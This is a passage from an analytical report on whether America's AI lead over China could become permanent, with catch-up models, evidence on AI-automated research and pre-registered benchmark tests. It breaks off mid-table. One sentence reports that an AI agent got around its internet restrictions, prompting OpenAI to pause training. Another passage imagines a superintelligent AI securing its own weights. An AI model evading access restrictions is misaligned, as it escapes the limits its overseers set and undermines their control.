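The defenses may also take time to work. A lab that collected millions of exchanges by July can keep training on them for months, though it will learn from them only what the summer's models could do. Models trained only on data gathered after October will probably not appear until 2027, and by then the chip limits will be affecting them too.

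## Could a lead become impossible to close?

A follower that learns from the leader can stay close for years without being able to overtake it. Gan's model shows when this happens and how long such a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The model doesn't imply that any lead is permanent, because the follower could still speed up its own research. The argument for a permanent lead is that AI systems that do AI research might let the leader extend an advantage of a few months until no rival could close it.

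### Why the last stretch is the slowest

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G, since a follower has more to learn when it is further behind. The follower's speed is therefore

a + δG

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. Starting from a gap of G₀ at the halt, the gap after t months is

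G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares what the follower was learning from the leader at the halt with what it was discovering on its own.

If the follower had been keeping pace, both sides were moving at speed a + δG₀, so the calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves a formula that depends only on u:

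T*/lag = (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u

When there is almost no diffusion, u is close to 0 and the ratio is close to 1, so the follower needs about as long as its lag. The ratio grows without limit as u rises.

Gan's main case is a six-month lag with u = 3.9. If the leader has been gaining one point a month, the follower is six points behind. The follower then gains about 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, or 13% of the gap. The formula gives a ratio of 2, so catching up takes 12 months.

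| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | From own research, per month | From diffusion, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 points | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

A follower that kept its original speed would catch up in six months. This one still has almost a third of the gap left by then and needs another six months to close it.

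### When can the follower pass?

If the leader moves at a steady speed v instead of halting, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month and settles toward (v − a)/δ. The follower never passes the leader if v is at least a. In the example, the leader could cut its speed by almost 80% and still stay ahead permanently. If it slowed to 0.1 points a month, which is less than the follower's own research produces, the follower would pass it after about 16 months.

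The same formulas apply to a leader that speeds up. The next table shows where the example settles in the long run if a and δ stay the same.

| Leader's speed, per month | Gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.2 points | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 1 point | 6.0 points | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2 points | 13.5 points | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |
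| 4 points | 28.6 points | 7.2 months | 22.4 months |

The calendar lag hardly changes when the leader accelerates. Even if the leader gained a hundred points a month, the lag would stay below 1/δ, or about 7.5 months. But the gap in points and the catch-up time keep growing. So the lead could be getting harder to close even though China's lag has stayed fairly steady at half a year.

This result assumes that 13% of the gap diffuses each month however wide it is. A follower that lacks the chips to use what it learns would fall further behind than the table shows.

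### How much depends on the 81%?

In Gan's fuller version, compute grows, and research gets faster as models improve. Diffusion then supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, close to the 80% in the simple example. Both numbers follow from the assumed lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured them.

The result is sensitive to the lag. The AI Futures Project's scenario allowed a lag of four to eight months, with a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. In the simple model, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

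Gan used the fuller model to calculate how the catch-up time changes if the lag is fixed at six months and the follower does more of the work itself. The last column applies if the follower secretly restarts two years into a mutual pause, while compute keeps growing.

| Follower's progress from diffusion | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time now | Catch-up time after a 24-month pause |
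|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| None, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

In the last row, the follower catches up in less time than its lag because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

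The first row of the table fits China poorly. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so a follower with 0.13 of the leader's research speed corresponds to one with only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Estimates of China's actual compute range from a sixteenth to a seventh of America's. On Gan's assumption, Chinese labs would have 0.25 to 0.38 of the American research speed, for which the table suggests a catch-up time of roughly eight to nine and a half months.

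This is a crude check, because it uses national totals and ignores how hard Chinese chips are to train on. Gan's leader and follower are also generic and aren't estimates of the US and China. But 12 months is probably too high a figure for America's real margin.

Changing what happens after the halt has a smaller effect. Halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. A leader that became much better at keeping secrets would gain only about three months, because the follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

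Compute growth matters more in a long mutual pause because it shortens the time each country has to respond to cheating. A follower that secretly restarted after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who took 10 months to detect a restart would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

### From months to a decisive advantage

Gan's follower always catches up with a halted leader if it has enough time. The argument for a permanent lead is that the follower may not have enough time.

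In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its owner dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point beyond which the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI improves fast enough.

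The argument that a lead could become impossible to close starts from a feedback loop. A lab builds an AI that is good at AI research and uses it to build a better one, which does the research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A rival that entered the loop six months later would then be six months behind while each month brought more progress than the last.

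Gan's fuller model shows how large this effect could be. In the model, a leader moving at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes only the last three months.

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months behind. When the leader is at the first milestone, the capability gap is about 6% of the distance between the two milestones. When the leader reaches the second, the rival has covered only 29% of that distance, so the gap is 71%. The gap has grown twelvefold, although the rival is still six months behind.

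But six months later, the rival reaches the same point. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to do something the rival can't reverse.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions automating key industries, which could multiply what a country produces. Aschenbrenner expects a military advantage that would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such an advantage could replace the system of independent states with a hierarchy under one of them.

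These descriptions of what a superintelligent AI might make possible are much less detailed than the models of the race itself. Gan's main estimates of catastrophe risk explicitly assume that the race ends when the first country reaches superintelligence, for example because that country intervenes to stop the other program. If the leader can't or won't intervene, an enormous gap may last only half a year.

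### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI systems now do a large part of the work at the leading labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) says that AI is increasingly building the next version of itself. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest of six levels on Epoch AI's scale, meaning the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

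Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. But The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. It also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

The agents are also getting better at parts of research that involve judgment. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers and found that its Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that, in one test, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later.

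However, having agents lead a quarter of the work may barely speed up the lab as a whole if people still do the slowest part. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace, which suggested that the agents' effect was still modest.

An outside assessment in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave evidence against that finding. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible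 that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The estimate that the pace doubled is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It also depends on internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, the redactions themselves limit what rivals can learn.

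By the earlier table's rough estimates, the catch-up time would eventually rise from 12 months to about 17 if all American labs doubled their pace and the follower's own research didn't speed up. The calendar lag would rise by less than a month, so the change would barely show in comparisons of public models.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A lab can double its pace and still depend on a steady supply of new chips and staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in chips or staff.

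Suppose, as in the paper's calculation, that researchers double algorithmic efficiency, so that a given capability takes half as much training compute. Past data suggest that this would raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The better models then make research more productive. But new ideas get harder to find, and on the paper's figures, research effort has to double each time efficiency does to keep progress at the same rate.

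The acceleration sustains itself only if 4.5 points of extra capability at least double the effective research effort, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had almost no effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, but more recently Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, and the loop fades unless the lab adds people or chips.

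The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, so the true gain may be well below 9%. But it seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The paper's threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The paper lists another estimate, which covers the whole training process, of a tenfold yearly improvement. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough.

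Other evidence raises the estimated threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort has therefore probably grown faster than the paper assumes, which means labs are getting less progress from each unit of effort. The loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but nobody knows how far below the threshold it was.

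This is consistent with METR's doubling, because AI can make a lab much faster while the lab still needs more chips every year to keep accelerating. The two sources aren't fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

Forecasts vary widely. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

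The question is no longer fringe. Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that such an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

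### What could keep rivals in the race?

**Chips.** Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. A lab that suddenly had a million capable AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to share. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute have been inconclusive.

People can be a bottleneck too. The Decoder reports that human code review already slows Anthropic down. If AI did 90% of a lab's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the lab would be at most ten times as fast.

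A shortage of compute would make a sudden intelligence explosion less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily help China. If chips limit how many AI researchers a country can run, the country with seven times as many chips keeps a large advantage. The slower pace would mainly give China time to build more chips of its own.

If AI research runs into diminishing returns, the leader would get stuck first, and followers would catch up. Some parts of AI training have a natural limit. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast. AI research agents may also improve the easy parts quickly and then have to wait for progress on the hard ones, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". METR has observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic so far, according to thezvi, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible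 bottlenecks.

AI could also get much better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making code run faster, but improve slowly at everything else. The leader would then have an overwhelming advantage in programming and mathematics, but not in industry or war.

The more AI research depends on a trained model, the more a rival gains by stealing it. Stolen weights would give the rival the leader's automated researcher at once, though the rival would still need chips to run it. Copying through paid access is easier to prevent, because the leader can keep its best research model in-house, but it then gives up revenue from its most valuable product. Rivals can also learn from the leader's departing employees, as they do now.

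**Rivals can automate too.** Anthropic's and METR's figures describe one American company, but the feedback loop isn't specific to America. In Gan's model, better AI also makes the follower more productive, by the same factor as the leader. This narrows the leader's margin but doesn't erase it. If both countries race at full speed, the follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9 months.

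The follower's government could also pool its companies' chips in a national project. DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's advanced compute and China as a whole has about 10%, so pooling it all would give one Chinese lab about ten times what DeepSeek has. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, a tenfold increase would roughly triple it.

In the simple example, this would raise the follower's own research from 0.2 to 0.65 points a month and cut the lag to less than three months. The follower still couldn't pass a leader moving at full speed, but it would eventually pass one that had slowed to half speed. Pooling might work less well than this, since officials could back the wrong approach and China's labs would no longer compete with each other.

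A country that expects to be subjugated by a rival's AI has reason to stop the race by force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect states in that position to consider sabotage and even military attacks. They also argue that a decisive advantage probably requires a lead large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that such a lead is hard to get.

As part of their argument, they discuss the view that military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of systems such as drones. If so, a leader would need time to turn better software into factories and weapons, and China already has large manufacturing capacity. A few months may be enough to design a superior weapon, but that is very little time to build and deploy it at scale.

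Local opposition could slow the leader. It helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The leader might also choose to slow down, as some of its own executives have proposed. In Gan's model, it could do so for a long time without losing the lead, but each month of slower progress would leave it less time to respond to a rival that did not slow down.

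### What the strongest claim requires

For today's American lead to become unassailable through automated research, most or all of the following would have to be true:

- AI research becomes self-sustaining in the US and stays that way long enough to open a very large gap, without running out of chips, data or easy improvements.
- The improvement extends beyond coding and mathematics to the abilities that give a country power over others.
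- No rival gets the leader's models or methods in time to use them, and no rival starts a comparable acceleration of its own soon enough.
- The leader can turn its advantage into something durable within the months it has, such as control over chip production or a defense against nuclear weapons.
- Rivals who see this coming can't stop it by sabotage, attack or the threat of either.
- The leader chooses to use its advantage this way.

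The conditions aren't independent, because a sufficiently fast and broad acceleration would make several of the others easier to meet. A superintelligent AI might secure its own weights, plan the factories and defend against sabotage. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore tend to think a lead of months could be enough, while those who expect a slower takeoff tend to find the whole list implausible.

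The first condition is closest to being met. Anthropic's research has probably sped up, and estimates of the feedback loop are so close to the threshold that a different reasonable input would move them across it. There is hardly any direct evidence on the last four conditions, because nobody has yet had an AI that could test them.

Even if every condition held, today's leading lab might not win. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another within weeks, and a lab in second place could be the first to start the loop. If the acceleration took several months, more than one American company would probably go through it at nearly the same time. The American lead could then become permanent even if no single company's lead did. Britain's share would depend on whether Washington and Alphabet let Google DeepMind's London staff keep access to the models.

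## How can the claim be tested?

Nobody can yet observe most of the conditions for a permanent lead, but anyone with a spreadsheet can check the weaker claims. One kind of result would also refute the strongest claim. Most of the work needs no special access, because Epoch AI lets people download and reuse its scores.

### Fix the rules before looking

The available tests disagree so much that someone who chooses the rules after seeing the scores can get nearly any answer. Medical researchers avoid this problem by publishing their plan before a trial starts. A plan for testing the American lead could look like this:

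1. Choose one claim: that the labs lead now, that they will lead until a stated date, or that no feasible effort could overtake them. For the last claim, also state which efforts count as feasible and whether the leader keeps working at full speed.
2. List the developers on each side. Here the leaders are all companies with headquarters in the US, plus Google DeepMind, and the rivals are everyone else.
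3. Name the tests, include some with questions that developers can't see, and use a single edition of each.
4. Date every model by its public release. Then repeat the calculation with two months added to the American lead, to allow for models that the labs hold back.
5. Write down the refuting result. For the claim that the labs lead now, it could be a rival model that beats every American model by more than the margin of error, both on Epoch's index and on the held-out tests.

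Any test of the claim should include rivals outside China too. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reports that Sakana AI of Tokyo and a Chinese company both claimed in June to have matched Anthropic's Mythos. Such a claim shouldn't count until someone else confirms it on tests the developer hasn't seen. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked much weaker when CAISI tested it that way.

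Kimi K3's results show why the tests have to be chosen in advance. The model came first in Arena's ranking of web pages and, according to scaling01, was level with Claude Fable 5 at the frontier on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast code for AI chips. Someone choosing tests in July could have used those two to claim that China had caught up, or FrontierMath to claim that it hadn't.

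The choice of dates can matter just as much. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter puts the gap at under two months, arguing that Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. (The releases were 2.4 months apart.) Someone replies that the gap is about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in-house in February, whereas Moonshot probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Public release dates are the better default because outsiders can check them.

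### Why no result can prove it

One success by a rival would refute the claim that a lead is unassailable, but no number of failures can prove it, because the rival may not have tried as hard as it could. Chinese labs, for example, still work with modest resources. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do.

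Years of staying ahead do make the claim more likely, but only slowly. Suppose a reader initially thinks the lead is equally likely to be unassailable or merely strong, and that a merely strong lead has a 90% chance of surviving each year. After t years in front, the probability that the lead is unassailable is

1/(1 + 0.9^t)

Suppose the lead is as likely as not to be unassailable, and that a merely strong lead would have a 10% chance of being lost each year. If the lead lasts one year, the probability that it is unassailable rises to 53%. After five years it is 63%, and after ten it is only 74%, because a merely strong lead would last ten years about a third of the time.

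An apparent refutation also needs checking against the claim's conditions. If a Chinese model took first place while American labs had stopped training, it would refute the claim that the lead can survive a slowdown, but not the claim that the lead holds while those labs train at full speed. A model built from stolen American weights would refute the claim only if the lead was supposed to survive theft.

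### Test 1: How long do American records go unmatched?

One way to test the claim is to count the months between the release of each American model that set a record on Epoch's index and the release of the first Chinese model that matched or beat its score. The table shows these gaps, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. It starts with the first reasoning models because the frontier began to move faster then.

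| American record-setter | Score | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Months to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
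| o3-pro | 147.5 | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
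| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5 March 2026 | None yet | More than 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 23 April 2026 | None yet | More than 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 9 June 2026 | None yet | More than 2.8 |

The last three waits had not ended when Epoch collected the data. The data showed only that Fable 5's wait, for example, would be longer than 2.8 months. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

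Leaving these models out makes China look faster than it is, because a recent record can enter the calculation only if a Chinese lab matched it quickly. The median of the ten completed waits is 6.6 months. Treating the three unmatched models as if China had matched them on 1 September understates the wait even more, giving a median of 6.0 months.

A survival curve uses each unfinished wait for as long as it has lasted. Medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The curve starts at 100%. Each time a match occurs, the share of records still unmatched is multiplied by

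1 − d/n

where n is the number of records that were still unmatched and in the data just before that point, and d is the number that China matched at that point.

Fable 5's record ends at 2.8 months, so 12 records remain when the earliest match occurs at 3.8 months. GPT-5.5 Pro's record ends one day after the match at 4.3 months, and GPT-5.4 Pro's ends just before the two matches at 6.0 months.

| Length of wait | Records remaining | Matches | Share still unmatched |
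|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 months | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| 4.3 months | 11 | 1 | 83% |
| 5.3 months | 9 | 1 | 74% |
| 6.0 months | 7 | 2 | 53% |
| 7.1 months | 5 | 1 | 42% |

The median wait is 7.1 months, the point at which the share falls below half. The usual 95% interval runs from about 5.3 to 7.6 months. This interval is too narrow because the method assumes that the ten matches are independent, but only six Chinese models account for all of them.

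The result doesn't depend much on near-ties. Qwen3-235B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points. If it had scored slightly lower, that match would have come two months later, with a DeepSeek model, but the median would still be 7.1 months. The starting date matters more. Starting from GPT-4 adds five records and lowers the median to 6.2 months, even though GPT-4 went unmatched for 18 months.

A median lag of about seven months is good evidence that American labs are ahead now, but no evidence that they can't be overtaken, because matching an old record is much easier than setting a new one.

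### Test 2: Is the lag changing?

The lag is shortest on the day of a big Chinese release, so it is better measured on dates chosen in advance. The next table uses the first day of each quarter and gives the time since an American model first beat China's best score at that date, again using Epoch AI's September data.

| Date | Best Chinese model | First American record above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
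| 1 January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-mini | 3.6 months |
| 1 April 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 3.4 months |
| 1 July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | o1 | 6.4 months |
| 1 October 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | o3 | 5.5 months |
| 1 January 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 8.5 months |
| 1 April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT-5 | 7.8 months |
| 1 July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.6 months |

A straight line through all seven dates rises by 0.7 months a quarter, suggesting that China is falling behind, but a line through only the last three falls by almost a month a quarter, suggesting that it is catching up. Anyone who wants to report a trend should therefore choose the period before looking at the data.

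Errors in the scores make the trend even harder to see. scaling01's early score for Kimi K3 had a 90% interval of 4.3 points. The frontier moves by 14 points a year, so the interval is

4.3/14 × 12 ≈ 3.7 months

wide. One release can't distinguish a lag of six months from a lag of eight.

More releases help, but slowly. The ten finished waits in Test 1 have a standard deviation of about 1.7 months. Suppose the true average wait changed by two months, and a reader wanted an 80% chance of noticing this and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of matches needed on each side of the change would be

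n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.7/2)² ≈ 11.3

Measuring the effect of the November chip rule this way would take 12 matches before the rule and 12 after it. The last ten matches took 18 months, so at that rate the test would run until about September 2028. It would take longer if one Chinese model again matched several records on the same day.

Trends for single companies are even less reliable. scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it. More than a quarter of the apparent pace therefore comes from one model, whose score scaling01 had to estimate.

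### Test 3: What happened after the shocks of 2026?

A sudden change can be more informative than a trend if it affects only one side or one input. In 2026, American labs interrupted some of their own training, and Chinese labs lost some of their access to American models and chips. These events can serve as rough natural experiments.

**Pauses by the leaders.** According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks around the same time. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause further training of its most capable models.

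If the claim is only that US and UK labs lead now, they should still be ahead when they resume work after pauses of a few weeks. If the claim is that they will stay ahead until a certain date, they should also resume with a large enough margin to last until then. If the claim is that their lead is unassailable even if they slow down, it should survive a pause of any length, which pauses of a few weeks can hardly test.

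The American labs stayed in front. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, solved 69.9% of FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming tasks, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. It scored 174 on Epoch's index, at the top of the 90% range for the next record, based on Epoch's September trend.

But even a complete two-week halt would set the leader back only about half a point on the index, far less than the error in a single model's score. These pauses were partial, labs could still release models they had already trained, and Google launched new models during them. The pauses therefore don't show how long the US could stop without losing its lead.

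ChinaTechNews reports that the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline in mid-June for all users outside America. If Chinese labs depended heavily on its answers, losing access should have weakened their next models. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, set a new Chinese record. This is weak evidence against dependence, because Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to K3.

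The suspension would hardly have changed the measured lead even if the rules had counted only models available worldwide, because GPT-5.5 Pro was almost level with Fable 5.

One test is whether Chinese labs fall further behind as they lose access to chips and training data. In November, the US restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, a few weeks after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation. A wider lag would fit all three claims about the American lead. A steady lag would be more informative, because it would mean that Chinese labs can do more on their own than their position as followers suggests. That would count against the claim that the lead is unassailable, without refuting it.

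The chip rule should affect Moonshot first. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. On Moonshot's usual schedule, Kimi K4 would be due in January 2027. If it comes out in mid-2027 instead, the rule probably had an effect.

A comparison between companies would be stronger evidence than one late model:

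| Company | Exposure to the chip-rental rule | Exposure to distillation defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | High: prefers overseas providers | High, according to US allegations |
| ByteDance | High: rents a lot of overseas compute | Low: says it doesn't distill |
| DeepSeek | Lower: moving to Huawei's chips | High, according to US allegations |

If ByteDance falls behind DeepSeek in 2027, chip restrictions are the more likely cause, whereas restrictions on distillation are more likely to be the cause if DeepSeek falls behind ByteDance. This test needs scores for ByteDance's recent models, which are missing from Epoch's September data. Z.ai would be a poor addition to the comparison because both kinds of restriction seem to have delayed its next flagship model.

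Neither measure cuts off access completely. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has begun to distill models from Google and Meta, now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to use. It has also given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. But according to Tom's Hardware, the region now has spare computing capacity, so Chinese labs could return quickly if Washington approved the licenses.

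The effect of the defenses may also be too small to interpret at first. Suppose they halve what a follower learns from the leader each month. In the simple catch-up model, a six-month lag would then grow by 3.3 months within a year if 80% of the follower's progress had come from the leader, and by 2.0 months if 40% had. That 1.3-month difference is smaller than the error on a single score.

### Test 4: Do the forecasts come true?

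A forecast that names a model and a date is easier to check than a general statement about the race. *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports two such forecasts from June. Elon Musk thought a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would probably arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Tang, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), replied that one would arrive in 2026.

In July, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' scores to the point where it reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score. For comparison, the table adds a 2025 claim about parity from RAND and another from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quotes "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute.

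| Forecaster | Prediction or claim | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | China likely to match American models in 2025 | Wrong: more than seven months behind in December |
| Fedasiuk, by August 2026 | China has caught up | Wrong on Epoch's index: 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when K3 came out |
| Tang, June 2026 | Match for Fable 5 in 2026 | Open |
| Musk, June 2026 | Rival to Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027 | Open |
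| scaling01, Moonshot's trend | Match for Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 (90% range 7 November to 22 February) | Open |
| scaling01, Z.ai's trend | The same on 31 December 2026 (24 October to 21 April) | Open |
| scaling01, China's trend | The same on 7 March 2027 (28 December to 18 June) | Open |

"Open" means no deadline or range has run out and no known score settles the question. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points below Fable 5 in September, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since.

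scaling01's forecasts need a better target than a fixed score. In July, scaling01 put Mythos Preview at 161 and Fable 5 at 160. By September, Epoch had raised Fable 5 to 162.5, so a Chinese model could reach 161 on the new scale and still be worse than Fable 5. The change is worth about two months of progress. A fairer rule would require a Chinese model to match Fable 5, the closest public model to Mythos Preview, in the same edition of the index.

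The survival curve from Test 1 shows that Chinese labs matched about 47% of earlier records within 6.7 months of release. Fable 5 will reach that age at the end of 2026, so Tang's forecast had roughly even odds before the autumn's restrictions and probably has worse odds now. Musk's deadline is much more likely to be met. If Fable 5 is still unmatched on 31 March 2027, its wait will be 9.7 months, longer than any in the table. GPT-5.4 Pro would pass the table's longest wait even sooner if no Chinese model matches it by 16 December 2026.

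Some smaller forecasts can already be checked. Before Epoch scored Kimi K3, scaling01 guessed 156–157, another commentator 157–158 and scaling01's followers 158–159. Epoch's September score was 157.3, within the other commentator's range. scaling01 had also estimated 158.3 by converting K3's Artificial Analysis score, then replaced that with a direct calculation of 155.5, which was supposed to be more accurate but turned out to be further off.

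Another of scaling01's forecasts was that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. It may never be possible to score this forecast fairly, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index.

Few of these forecasts came with a probability, which makes it hard to tell a bold guess from a cautious one. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people give probabilities on precisely worded questions. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that never happens scores 0.81, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25.

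Three questions would suit such a platform:

- Will a Chinese model released by 31 March 2027 score at least as high as Claude Fable 5 in the same edition of Epoch's index?
- Will a Chinese model hold the record on that index on any day before 1 January 2028?
- Will CAISI's next estimate of China's general lag be longer than eight months?

For the first question, the survival curve alone implies a probability close to 100%, but ten past matches are too few to justify that much confidence, especially after the autumn's restrictions.

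### What would each result refute?

| Result | What it would refute | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
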